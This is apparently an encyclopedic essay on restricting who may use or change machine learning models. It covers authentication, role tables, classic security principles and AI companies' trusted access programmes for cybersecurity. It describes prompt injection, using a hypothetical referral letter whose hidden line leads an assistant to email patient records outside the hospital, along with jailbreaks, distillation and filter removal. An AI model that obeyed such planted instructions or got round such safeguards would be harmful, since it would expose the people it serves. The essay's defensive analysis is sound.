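# Restricting who may use or change a machine learning model through trusted interfaces

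## What it means to restrict who may use or change a model

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes largely from patterns in data rather than from rules that someone wrote out. Some models are dangerous for the same reason they are useful. For example, a model that finds flaws in a company's software for its security team could also find them for a thief. One response is for the model's owner to decide which people, devices and accounts may reach the interfaces used to run or change the model, and what each may do there.

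An *interface* is any channel through which someone can use or change a model, and an *interface restriction* is a rule about who may use that channel and for which operations. Passwords and permissions have long restricted access to files and databases in the same way. Interface restrictions on commercial AI models date from roughly 2020.

### Invoking and modifying

*Invoking* a model means sending it an input and receiving its output, and *modifying* it means changing how it behaves from then on.

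A radiologist who submits a scan and reads the result has invoked a model, and so has a traveller who looks into the camera at an automatic passport gate. Interfaces for invoking a model include keyboards, microphones, cameras, the apps built around them, and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another. Programs can send API requests without anyone at a screen, and a single API account can carry requests from thousands of people.

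People modify a model through other channels. The most basic is access to the *weights*, the numbers a model learned in training, which *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank CFG, describes as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes an existing model's weights. Some providers sell it as a service, so customers can upload examples and use the altered model without holding the weights. The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each user's input. Anyone who can edit it can turn a general assistant into one that discusses only tax. An administrator's console controls settings, accounts and filters. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which controls on running models are feasible, lists what OpenAI's administrative interface covers: audit logs, invitations, users, projects, API keys,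 spending alerts, data retention and rate limits.

The distinction between using a model and changing it is sometimes unclear. Text typed into a chat can greatly change the answer without affecting other users, but the same text saved as a system prompt affects every later conversation.

Some attacks also bypass any interface of this kind. In a presentation for the US standards agency NIST, Apostol Vassilev sorts attackers by what they control: queries, the model, the training data or the source code. Query access corresponds to invoking the model, and control of the model corresponds to modifying it. Someone who tampers with the training data changes the model before its owner puts any interface in front of it.

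### Who is asking, and what they may do

*Authentication* establishes who is making a request. *Authorization* decides whether that party may do what it asks.

Authentication has a narrower meaning in technical use than in everyday speech. In the *Glossary* to NIST's digital identity guidelines, finalised in July 2025 (NIST, 2025), a person authenticates by proving possession and control of something tied to an account, such as a password or a security key. This shows that the user is either the returning account holder or someone else who has the holder's credentials. Establishing the holder's real-world identity requires *identity verification*, a check against documents, registries or a live photograph. A service can authenticate every request while verifying the identity of almost none of its users. *Beyond Training*, for example, calls for API platforms to use authenticated accounts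 and traceable requests, but not the full customer checks that banking rules require.

NIST's *authorization* entry lists about a dozen definitions from different standards. The most useful one here defines it as the process of verifying that a requested action is approved for a specific party. The party need not be human, since NIST also applies authentication to devices and running programs.

Authentication and authorization fail in different ways. A nurse who logs in with her own password and tries to retrain the hospital's model passes authentication, but the authorization rules block the retraining. A thief who logs in with her password can do everything she is allowed to do, even though the authorization rules are working correctly.

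A model's owner can restrict access by device, account or operation. To restrict by device, the owner accepts requests only from machines it manages, each of which must send technical evidence of its identity and condition. This stops a stranger from using a stolen password on their own laptop, but it doesn't stop a visitor from using an unlocked workstation. To restrict by account, the owner issues logins or keys, which it can limit with quotas and expiry dates or cancel. To restrict by operation, the owner checks each request against rules for what that account may do, so a login can let someone query the model but not fine-tune it.

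Developers tend to combine these measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, covering NVIDIA's NeMo fine-tuning tool, in which the company promises to require API keys, check the identity of heavy users, cap requests, restrict weights to essential staff and limit users' freedom to fine-tune. The same assessment gave the framework 0% for proof that its containment measures would be enough. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers get, lists monitoring alongside identity checks and controls on capability. Logs don't prevent misuse by themselves, but an owner who never checks them has little reason to cancel any account.

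### A hospital's diagnostic model

Biologists face the same design problem with models that propose new proteins. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) recommends giving each role only the permissions its work requires. For example, an imaginary hospital owns a model that reads chest scans and drafts a finding. Clinicians use the model, an in-house developer maintains it, an administrator runs the accounts and settings, and an outside vendor services the viewing software. The model's raw scores are its exact numerical confidence in each possible diagnosis, and its filters reject poor scans and hold back doubtful findings.

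| Operation | Clinician | Developer | Administrator | Outside vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Yes, for current patients: the model exists for this | Yes, on test scans: checking a change needs no live records | No: running accounts requires no diagnoses | Yes, on test scans during a booked repair: the vendor has to reproduce faults |
| See raw scores | No: a short verbal grade is enough for care, and exact scores help a copyist | Yes: errors are hard to trace without them | No: no task calls for them | No: the vendor could train a rival model on them |
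| Edit instructions | No: one doctor's change would reach every colleague's patients | Yes, in a test copy | Approval only: releases the developer's draft and cannot write one | No: a break-in at the vendor would reach the wards |
| Fine-tune | No: a clinician can report errors but has no means of testing a retrained model | Yes, on approved data, in a test copy | Approval only: signs off the release | No: it would put patient records in outside hands |
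| Change filters | No: the person a filter stops should not be able to switch it off | Proposal only: whoever trains the model should not also relax its checks | Yes, with a log entry and a second signature | No: repairing a viewer never requires it |
| Copy weights | No: a copy works without any of these rules | No: training runs through a service that keeps the file | Only with a second person, for encrypted backups | No: the hospital cannot recall a copy from another firm's machines |

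Nobody in the table can do everything. Even the administrator, who has full access in many offices, cannot get a diagnosis from the model. Some of these permissions are debatable. A hospital might well show clinicians the raw scores, because a doctor who sees 0.51 instead of "pneumonia" may look again, but the scores would also give anyone trying to copy the model more useful data.

The developer trains the weights but has no right to copy them. This restriction follows the reasoning of Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. They want few people to be able to reach the weights on their own authority, so they propose running ordinary development work through interfaces that security staff can harden. They would also end each person's access once the need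 for it ends, which is why the vendor may query the model only during a booked repair.

These restrictions depend on how well roles match people. A doctor who also trains models has two roles. If the hospital puts both on one login, a thief who steals it gets the permissions of both roles.

### Safeguards, weights and ways round the interface

*Safeguards* are the refusals that developers train into a model and the automatic filters on its inputs and outputs. They apply regardless of who is using the model. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, illustrates the difference between limiting a model for everyone and restricting who may use it with the example of a developer who does not want a language model to diagnose patients. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, but then the model would lack that knowledge for all users, including medical students. Alternatively,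 the developer could vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses, which keeps the knowledge in the model but relies on telling applicants apart.

Owners have reason to want both. A filter usually has only the words of a request as input, and a toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same words. Users can also get past a model's refusals with specially crafted inputs, called jailbreaks, and Shah and colleagues doubt that training can ever make a model fully resistant to them. They treat access restrictions as a separate layer, alongside safety training, monitoring and security for the weights. In one arrangement they discuss, a request on a dangerous subject triggers a check on whether the user has passed a review. A jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals does not change the user's review status.

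An interface restriction works only while people have no other way to use or change the model. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately, ask it anything and fine-tune its refusals away. Shevlane explains that this is because a model is both information (a file that people can inspect and copy) and a tool that does work on the right computer. An interface lets people use the tool without getting the file, which he compares to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

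Releasing only part of a model is a poor compromise. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, in which case they could use it without restriction. Moulange and colleagues conclude that structured access is incompatible with openly published weights, and note that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter with a one-line edit.

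Sometimes a model has to run on the user's own machine. A self-driving car, for example, cannot rely on an internet connection. For such cases, Shevlane reviews methods that disguise a model's structure, make its performance drop sharply when someone alters the weights, or require a secret key before it works properly. He still considers a copy on the user's machine much harder to control than a hosted service.

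Customers can also copy a hosted model, at least in part, through permitted use. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, and a customer can collect enough outputs to do this by asking many questions. Shah and colleagues cite research that recovered approximate weights or details of a model's design from ordinary queries. They are unsure how much distillation would transfer dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses dangerous questions gives few dangerous answers to train on. Quotas slow the copying, but customers can get around them by opening more accounts.

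### Four kinds of misuser

An outsider has no account, so they look for an interface that its owner left open or try to access the weights directly. The defences that matter are authentication and ordinary computer security.

An impostor authenticates with someone else's password or key, or opens an account under a false identity. In an injection attack, one technique listed in NIST's *Glossary*, the attacker feeds a forged document image or a fake video into the identity check. The impostor then has all the permissions of the account's role.

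A reseller's customer may never deal with the model's owner. This is often normal business, as when a company builds an app on someone else's model and passes along its customers' requests. The intermediary may also be a *relay*, a server that sends many people's requests through accounts that don't belong to those people. In both cases, the owner's records show the intermediary's account, and the owner relies on the intermediary to know who is making the requests.

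The remaining case is an approved user with bad intent, who gives a real name, logs in with the right password and asks for a permitted operation, so every check correctly passes. The owner can still keep permissions narrow, monitor their use and withdraw them afterwards. Whether this case counts as misuse depends on the definition. Vassilev defines misuse of generative AI as deliberately circumventing the owner's technical restrictions, while Shah and colleagues define it as using a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. An approved user can cause such harm without circumventing any restrictions, so an owner who counts only broken restrictions will miss it.

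### From GPT-3 to structured access

In 2019, OpenAI worried that its language model GPT-2 might be misused, so it at first published only the smaller versions, which it expected to write less convincing fake news. Shevlane does not count this as restricted access, since anyone who downloaded a version could do as they liked with it. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, private.

OpenAI (2020) opened its API as a private trial on 11 June 2020, limiting access to customers and uses it had approved. Its launch notes, as updated that September, describe a required review before any application went live. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the application was, how the applicant would deal with misuse, and who the end users would be. OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API over publishing the models. One concerned misuse, since OpenAI could adjust access if a use turned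 out to be harmful. The other two were revenue and the expense of running such large models.

OpenAI was wary of open-ended applications of GPT-3, such as general chatbots, but was likely to accept a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions. Shevlane describes how a developer could build one. The application's code inserts each question into a fixed template of sample exchanges, including one in which the chatbot declines a question about politics, and the model tends to continue the pattern. This is close to a *constrained interface*, which offers only a fixed set of operations, but it falls short because the restriction depends on the model following the pattern.

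By September 2020 OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications for access, and OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 working apps the following March. On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries, crediting progress with its safeguards, but it continued to review applications and monitor use. In effect, the company replaced some of its control over who could get access with better safeguards.

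OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company's staff had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, often for purposes that the company had not expected or had thought rare, such as spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of outputs early on to hinder long pieces of propaganda, but a pilot study found that the cap had little effect on violations. These cases show that misuse came through the authorized interface, but the number of actors stopped is weak evidence of how well approval worked, because there is no estimate of how much misuse staff missed or the reviews deterred.

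Shevlane named the approach *structured access* in 2022 and defined it as a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system. In his account, it needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what and how. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. He thought hosted services were the natural way to apply both, and hoped they could recover some benefits of open publication. For example, customers could propose fine-tuning for the developer to vet, or outside researchers could run tests on a model's inner workings without taking a copy.

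He also addressed the objection that restricting access concentrates power in the companies that own the models. He replied that governments could set the terms of access, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, and that open publication spreads power less than it seems to, because users are free to use the technology but have no say over how others use it. The second point is fair but limited, and companies will set the terms of access until a government does.

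Proposals for the most capable systems still use this approach. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would make these systems available only through hosted interfaces or structured access agreements, with identity checks, logging and revocation, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party. It also sets a capability limit above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access rules.

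## What security theory predicts

Engineers worked out the main principles behind structured access between 1972 and 1988 for shared computers whose users had different permissions. The principles concern where access is checked and who can bypass the check, so they apply to machine learning models with little change.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force ran most of its computers as closed systems. It cleared every user for the most secret information on the machine and kept everyone else out. Letting people with different clearances share one computer would be cheaper, but it would create a new threat from users with legitimate access who wrote programs to seize control of the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of a panel that studied the problem for the Air Force.

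The panel's central idea was the *reference monitor*, a checker between every program and the data, devices or other programs it tries to reach. The monitor compares each attempt with a list of what the user may do. This list can be a grid with a row for each user, a column for each thing they might reach, and permissions in the cells. The hospital's table of roles and operations is a small grid of this kind.

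Anderson set three conditions for the hardware and software that do the checking:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security system and has to meet the same standards.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works, or that it always runs.

He applied these conditions to a commercial system, the Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or print anything, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. Treating the whole operating system as the checker didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely. Testers had also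 broken into it repeatedly.

A model's owner can approximate a reference monitor with a gateway, a program that receives each request, looks up the account's permissions, and forwards or refuses the request. FINOS's *Model-interaction zero-trust guardrails*, a draft design from a foundation for open-source software in finance, calls for authentication and authorization on every request to a model.

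Security theory requires that the check always run, so it predicts that access restrictions can fail in an ordinary way, through a second route to the same model. Even if the gateway is sound, a forgotten test server, an old version of the API or a partner's platform may run the same weights with weaker checks. In the extreme case, someone runs a copy of the model on a machine with no gateway.

Refusals trained into a large model cannot serve as its reference monitor because they fail the size condition. They depend on billions of weights, which nobody can analyse completely. A program that compares an account with a list can be short enough to test thoroughly, so an owner should not rely on trained refusals for decisions that this kind of program could make, such as whether an account may fine-tune the model.

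Anderson also stated that the reference monitor concept assumes the system has positively identified every user at all times, physical security protects the machines and terminals, and nobody interferes with the lines between them. A reference monitor that is working correctly will therefore accept a borrowed login.

### Complete mediation and least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined security as the techniques that control who may use or modify a computer or the information in it. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

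The principle of *complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. It is close to Anderson's condition that the check always run, but Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly applied it to start-up, shutdown, maintenance and recovery after a crash. For example, an engineer who restores a model from a backup onto a spare machine has to put the gateway in place before that machine accepts requests.

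They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If a gateway checks an employee's permissions only when she logs in, and the company dismisses her an hour later, she can still use the model until her session ends. Credentials that expire quickly shorten this period. *Input threats*, part of an AI security guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, recommends them for *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software.

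Revoking someone's access in the middle of a task can cause harm. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that an owner may find it unacceptable to let a user finish, but that withdrawing access immediately may severely disrupt the user's work. An agent that loses its permissions halfway through reorganising a database could leave the database unusable.

*Least privilege*, the rule behind the hospital's table, gives every user and program only the permissions the job requires. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen password and shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer people and programs could have done the damage.

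Permissions to change permissions are easy to overlook. Saltzer and Schroeder asked how to find out whether a user, O'Hara, could ever reach a certain file. Checking O'Hara's current permissions is not enough, because O'Hara might be able to change them, or to change who may change them. In the hospital's table, the administrator may not query the model but manages the accounts, and so could create a clinician's login and use it. The hospital could close this gap by requiring a second person to approve each new account.

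Saltzer and Schroeder used the word *propagation* for when someone with access authorizes another person. A system can allow this openly and record it, but when someone lends a password, the log shows only the account holder's name. How often people share passwords depends partly on another of the eight principles, that protection should be easy to use correctly. If approval for a new account takes a month, some people will borrow a colleague's password instead, which takes a minute.

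Saltzer and Schroeder also considered control over information after its release. For example, a taxpayer might want an adviser to use her income figures without passing them to a company that compiles mailing lists. They found few computer systems that attempted such control, and described the mechanisms as incomplete. Distillation depends on the same lack of control, because a gateway controls who receives an answer but not what they do with it.

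### The trusted path

A password protects an account only if its owner types it into the right system. On a shared terminal, a user could leave behind a program that displayed a copy of the login screen, recorded the next person's password and quit with an error message. The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for rating the security of computer systems, addressed this threat with the *trusted path*, a direct connection between a person at a terminal and the part of the system that enforces security. Only the person or that part of the system can activate the connection, and other software cannot imitate it.

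Systems in the Orange Book's class B2 needed a trusted path for logging in. Systems in the stricter class B3 needed one whenever a user had to be sure of the connection, for instance when changing security level. On some office computers, people still have to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete, which ordinary programs cannot intercept, before they log in to Windows.

Web pages that copy an AI service's login screen are the modern form of the fake terminal. Chat interfaces create another way to deceive users, because the model's output appears in a window that users associate with the company. Someone who can influence that output could make it display a fake official notice that the session has expired and the user must enter a password.

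Many assistants ask the user for approval before they send a file or delete a record. If the model writes the request, its description may not match the action. The trusted path principle implies that ordinary software outside the model should display the approval box and fill in the file name and recipient from the command about to run.

Programs that call an API don't use a screen that an attacker could imitate. For agents, OWASP recommends mutual authentication, in which each side proves its identity to the other, instead of fixed keys that several programs share. None of this stops a user from lending a password on purpose, because the user knows which system the password is for.

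### Constrained interfaces and approved procedures

A constrained interface protects a function by giving users no way to request it. NIST's 1995 handbook *An Introduction to Computer Security* uses the example of a cash machine, which has a few buttons and usually no alphabetic keyboard, so a customer cannot ask it to list other people's balances. Menus work the same way, as do database views, which show each user only part of the data. For example, a clerk responsible for clients with surnames from A to C sees only those clients' records.

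Anderson judged that the Air Force's existing machines could not safely support general programming by users with different clearances, but that they could support a secure query system if users could only submit queries and not write programs. The remaining danger was a trap door, a hidden way past the controls that someone had planted while building the system. He concluded that everyone who designed or maintained the system would need a clearance. A model's owner can rarely meet that standard, because large models learn from text by millions of strangers, any of whom might try to plant something in that text.

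An open text box is closer to general programming than to a query system, because users can describe tasks that nobody foresaw. The hospital could instead give clinicians a screen with one button that submits a scan, and show the result as an entry from a fixed list of findings. A clinician at that screen cannot ask the model for anything else. This makes the model less useful, because the clinician also cannot ask reasonable questions that the designers left out.

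Security theory also predicts that users can bypass a restriction that exists only in the app's interface. If the app sends requests with a key that a user can extract, that user can send requests directly to the model and ask for anything the key permits. The server therefore has to enforce the same limits as the interface. An uploaded file is also free-form input, even if users can submit it only by pressing a button.

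Limits on *modifying* a model call for another idea, which David Clark and David Wilson set out in 1987. They argued that businesses worry about improper changes to their data at least as much as about secrecy. They proposed that people should change important data only through approved procedures, and that no single person should control every step. A bookkeeper, for example, cannot overwrite a total directly and has to record a payment through a program that keeps the accounts in balance. NIST's handbook gives an example of separated duties in which an office usually does not let the person who requests a payment also authorize it.

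For a model, the important data are the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the list of permissions. Under Clark and Wilson's rule, a developer who wanted to fine-tune the model would submit training examples to a fixed process that checked them, trained a test copy, ran evaluations and recorded the results. Someone else would then approve the release. The predictable failure is that an emergency shortcut, such as an engineer's permission to edit the live system prompt during an outage, stays in place after the outage ends. Separation of duties also fails if one person holds two accounts, if two people collude, or if the second person approves the release without reviewing it.

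The rule is weaker for models than for ledgers. An accounting program can confirm after every transaction that debits equal credits, but no comparable test confirms that a retrained model is safe. An approved procedure can show who changed the model, how they changed it, and which evaluations it passed, but it cannot guarantee that the change was good.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

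*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run, and they could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write files in the directory where it was stored, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to put the debugging output there. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

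The compiler had the customer's permissions for the customer's output and Tymshare's permissions for the statistics, but it could not specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy called such a program a *confused deputy*.

The obvious fixes had problems. Programmers could have made the compiler reject the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and the list of banned names would have grown with each new one. They could not ban the whole directory, because some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two sources of authority, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file. The customer would have no ticket for the billing file,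 so the compiler could not write there on the customer's behalf.

A language model that reads documents for someone is in much the same position as the compiler. It receives the owner's standing instructions, the user's request and the document as a single run of text, with no reliable way to keep the authority behind each part separate. *Prompt injection* exploits this by hiding instructions in material the model will read, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them.

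Suppose the hospital adds an assistant that can open patient records and send email with the clinician's permissions. A clinician asks it to summarize a referral letter, which contains a line she can't see asking for the patient's full record to be sent to an outside address. If the assistant complies, no access check has failed, because the clinician logged in properly and is allowed to read the record and send email. OWASP notes that authentication confirms identity but not intent. The person who wrote the line never needed an account. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, says more generally that such an attacker can use the functions connected to a model as if they were directly available.

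Hardy's argument also suggests why filters for suspicious phrases are a weak fix. Like a list of forbidden file names, they need updating with every new case, and they will block some legitimate documents, such as a security team's report about prompt injection. Capabilities look more promising. To summarise one letter, the hospital could give the assistant access only to that letter and a way to reply to that clinician. Even if the assistant followed the hidden line, it could not open other records or send outgoing email.

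This remedy works less well as tasks get broader. An assistant that answers a clinician's email has to read messages from strangers and reply to them, so it needs the permissions that a hidden instruction would exploit. The comparison with the compiler is also imperfect, because a compiler handles the same file name the same way every time, while a model may follow a hidden instruction one time and ignore it the next. Developers can train models to ignore hidden instructions more often, but only experiments can show how well that works.

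Chains of agents make the problem harder to trace. If the assistant passes part of its work to another agent, the second agent's requests may show only that the assistant made them. OWASP recommends that each request carry verifiable evidence of who started the chain. It also recommends that trust not pass along the chain automatically, so A should not trust C just because A trusts B and B trusts C. But even a perfect record of the chain would attribute the letter's instruction to the clinician.

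### Two illustrative calculations

A restriction can also fail because too many people have access, or because the owner approves the wrong people. The rates in both calculations below are invented for illustration.

Suppose an owner approves 3,000 people, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking access in the course of a year, whether by lending a password or by losing a key. Each person then has a 99.9% chance of not leaking. If the leaks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5%. The chance of at least one leak is

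1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95, or about 95%.

If 3,000 people are approved and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, three would leak on average. With 300 approved people, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26%. To reduce that chance to 5% with all 3,000, each person's risk would have to be about 1 in 58,000.

Independence is a questionable assumption because colleagues share offices, contractors and login systems. In the opposite case, the 3,000 people work at 30 organisations with 100 users each, and a leak at an organisation always exposes all of its accounts. If each person's annual risk is still 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3%. The average is still three leaked accounts a year, but they leak rarely and 100 at a time. Lent passwords probably resemble the independent case, and a break-in at a contractor probably resembles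 the clustered one. A shared weakness can also raise everybody's risk above 0.1%.

The calculation counts leaks but not how long they last. If each of the three leaked logins works for six months, outsiders get about 550 days of access. If the owner notices and cancels each one within a week, they get at most 21 days. Revocation and monitoring therefore matter even when some leak is almost certain. How much they matter depends on what an outsider wants. A spam business needs access for months, but someone with a single dangerous question needs only a few minutes, and canceling the login afterward does not take back the answer.

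Rate limits give monitoring more time to detect an attack. OWASP's example is an attack that needs 10,000 requests, which takes about a week at one request a minute. If the limit applies to each account separately, an attacker with 100 accounts could make them in 100 minutes.

For the second calculation, suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them (0.1%) are malicious. Suppose also that vetting catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the legitimate ones.

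| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious (100) | 10 | 90 |
| Legitimate (99,900) | 94,905 | 4,995 |

Vetting reduces the malicious share of users from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. It also turns away 55 legitimate applicants for every malicious one it stops. Whether vetting is worthwhile depends on how much harm ten malicious users can do and how much 4,995 legitimate users would lose.

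If rejected applicants can try again under other names, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, about 27 of the 100 get in within three attempts. In practice the chances would differ between applicants. Those who pass are likely to be the best prepared, and they may also be the most dangerous.

If the 94,905 legitimate users from one illustration leak access at the 0.1% annual rate from the other, about 95 of them will do so in a year, more than nine times the number of malicious people who passed the vetting. Stricter vetting would prevent few of these leaks unless it also screened out careless people. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a leak may not reach anyone harmful.

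Monitoring after admission gives the owner another chance to find the ten. Suppose it flags eight of them, along with 1% of the legitimate users. The owner then has 949 false alarms and eight real cases, and suspending every flagged account would be a mistake more than 99% of the time. Reviewing each case by hand would avoid most of those mistakes, but it takes time, and the eight may still have access during the review.

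### What remains after access control

OWASP's current guidance lists the risks that remain after an owner restricts a model to approved users. It advises owners to estimate the chance that an attacker already belongs to an authorized group, has compromised an authorized user through phishing, a stolen password, a hijacked session or coercion, or can bypass authentication or authorization. It also advises them to consider the exposure of any system that has to stay open to the public. OWASP adds that some attacks, such as indirect prompt injection, happen inside permitted sessions.

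An earlier version, OWASP's *Threats through use*, online in May 2024, described the remaining risk as attackers who log in as an authorized user, qualify as one, exploit a flaw in the access control, or find that anyone can become a user. The current text adds insiders, coercion and attacks inside permitted sessions, all of which can succeed while the access control works as designed.

The list leaves out copied weights because OWASP treats protecting stored model files as a separate control. But RAND, a research institute, counts model theft among the threats that restricting an interface helps reduce, though the restriction does little to stop an approved customer from distilling the model. OWASP gives no figures for how often the remaining risks occur, so its list is more useful for planning than for judging whether a restriction has succeeded.

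### The limits of proof

Before 1972, "tiger teams" had tried to break into various computer systems to test their security, and every attempt that Anderson's panel knew of had succeeded. Anderson argued that a failed attempt would have proved little, because the result would depend on the team's skill. The only safe conclusion would be that nobody knew whether the system was secure.

Saltzer and Schroeder explained that security is hard to prove because the aim is to prevent *all* unauthorized use, so a proof has to cover every possible threat, including those nobody has thought of. A single way around a restriction is enough to prove it inadequate. Theory alone is therefore enough to show that a gateway has no control over a copy of the weights on someone else's machine, or that a password check cannot distinguish someone using a borrowed password from its owner.

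Engineers can prove security properties for small parts of a system. An engineer might prove that a gateway never forwards a request from an unapproved account, but would still not know whether an approved account's holder sent the request, whether the answer is dangerous, or whether a second gateway exists. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that focusing on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may create false confidence in the whole system.

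Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why the effort needed for an attack is often hard to estimate. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities, so anyone who knows how fast an attacker can guess can work out how long it will resist attack. A mechanism that resists guessing fails only when someone makes a mistake or finds an error, and they thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long that would take. The 0.1% rate in the calculations above is also hard to estimate, because design principles do not determine how often approved people lend, lose or abuse their access. A rate ten times lower would cut the chance of at least one leak among 3,000 people from 95% to about 26%.

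## How companies decide who may use restricted models

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran a *trusted access programme*, which gives verified users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a strategy AI developers were converging on, one that lets them help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools.

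Both companies run such a programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of judging intent with the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code, and who may want to fix or exploit them.

The companies' published rules are good evidence of what the designers were trying to stop, but not of whether the designs work, because a rule reads the same whether or not staff enforce it.

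### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give organisations that secure important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to offer similarly capable models widely once it had new safeguards. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the programme gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became public or reached malicious users.

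Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with about 50 members. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that Anthropic was adding about 150 more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* lists healthcare, energy and communications among the new members' sectors. Each new member had to meet security requirements before getting access.

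By then, according to Anthropic, members had used the model to find more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. This is evidence that the model helps defenders, but it doesn't show whether anyone leaked or misused their access. The larger membership also means more logins that could leak.

In October 2026 Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into the top tier of a larger programme. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) exempts them from a new review for the models they already use. This avoids interrupting their work but relies on an earlier check, a shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

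### One model under two names

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The public got Fable, which has strong safeguards, and Glasswing members got Mythos, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Separate AI systems called *classifiers* check requests to Fable for signs of cybersecurity work, biology, chemistry or distillation. If a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice.

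In Anthropic's early data, Fable's classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes people who used Fable for essays and spreadsheets, so it gives little idea of how often the classifiers interrupted security analysts. Anthropic acknowledged that it had set the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

The public had no interface to Mythos Preview, so an outsider needed a member's login or a copy of the weights to use it. With Fable, anyone can send requests to the restricted model, and only the classifiers keep them from its full abilities, so someone who gets past the classifiers doesn't need to impersonate a Mythos user. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every broadly effective jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that its staff can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

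Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that people may now use the public version of the model to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. The classifiers still redirect requests for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cyber safeguards per session than with Fable 5. As the public model's safeguards become more precise, fewer people need special approval, much as better safeguards let OpenAI drop its waiting list for GPT-3.

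The two versions remain separate products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a public model whose flagged requests go to Opus models, and directs professionals whose work this disrupts to separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

### Three tiers of cybersecurity access

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally had one level of access, which gave vetted security professionals Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. On 6 October, Anthropic announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos, in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The table gives the main terms of the current rules, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

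| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
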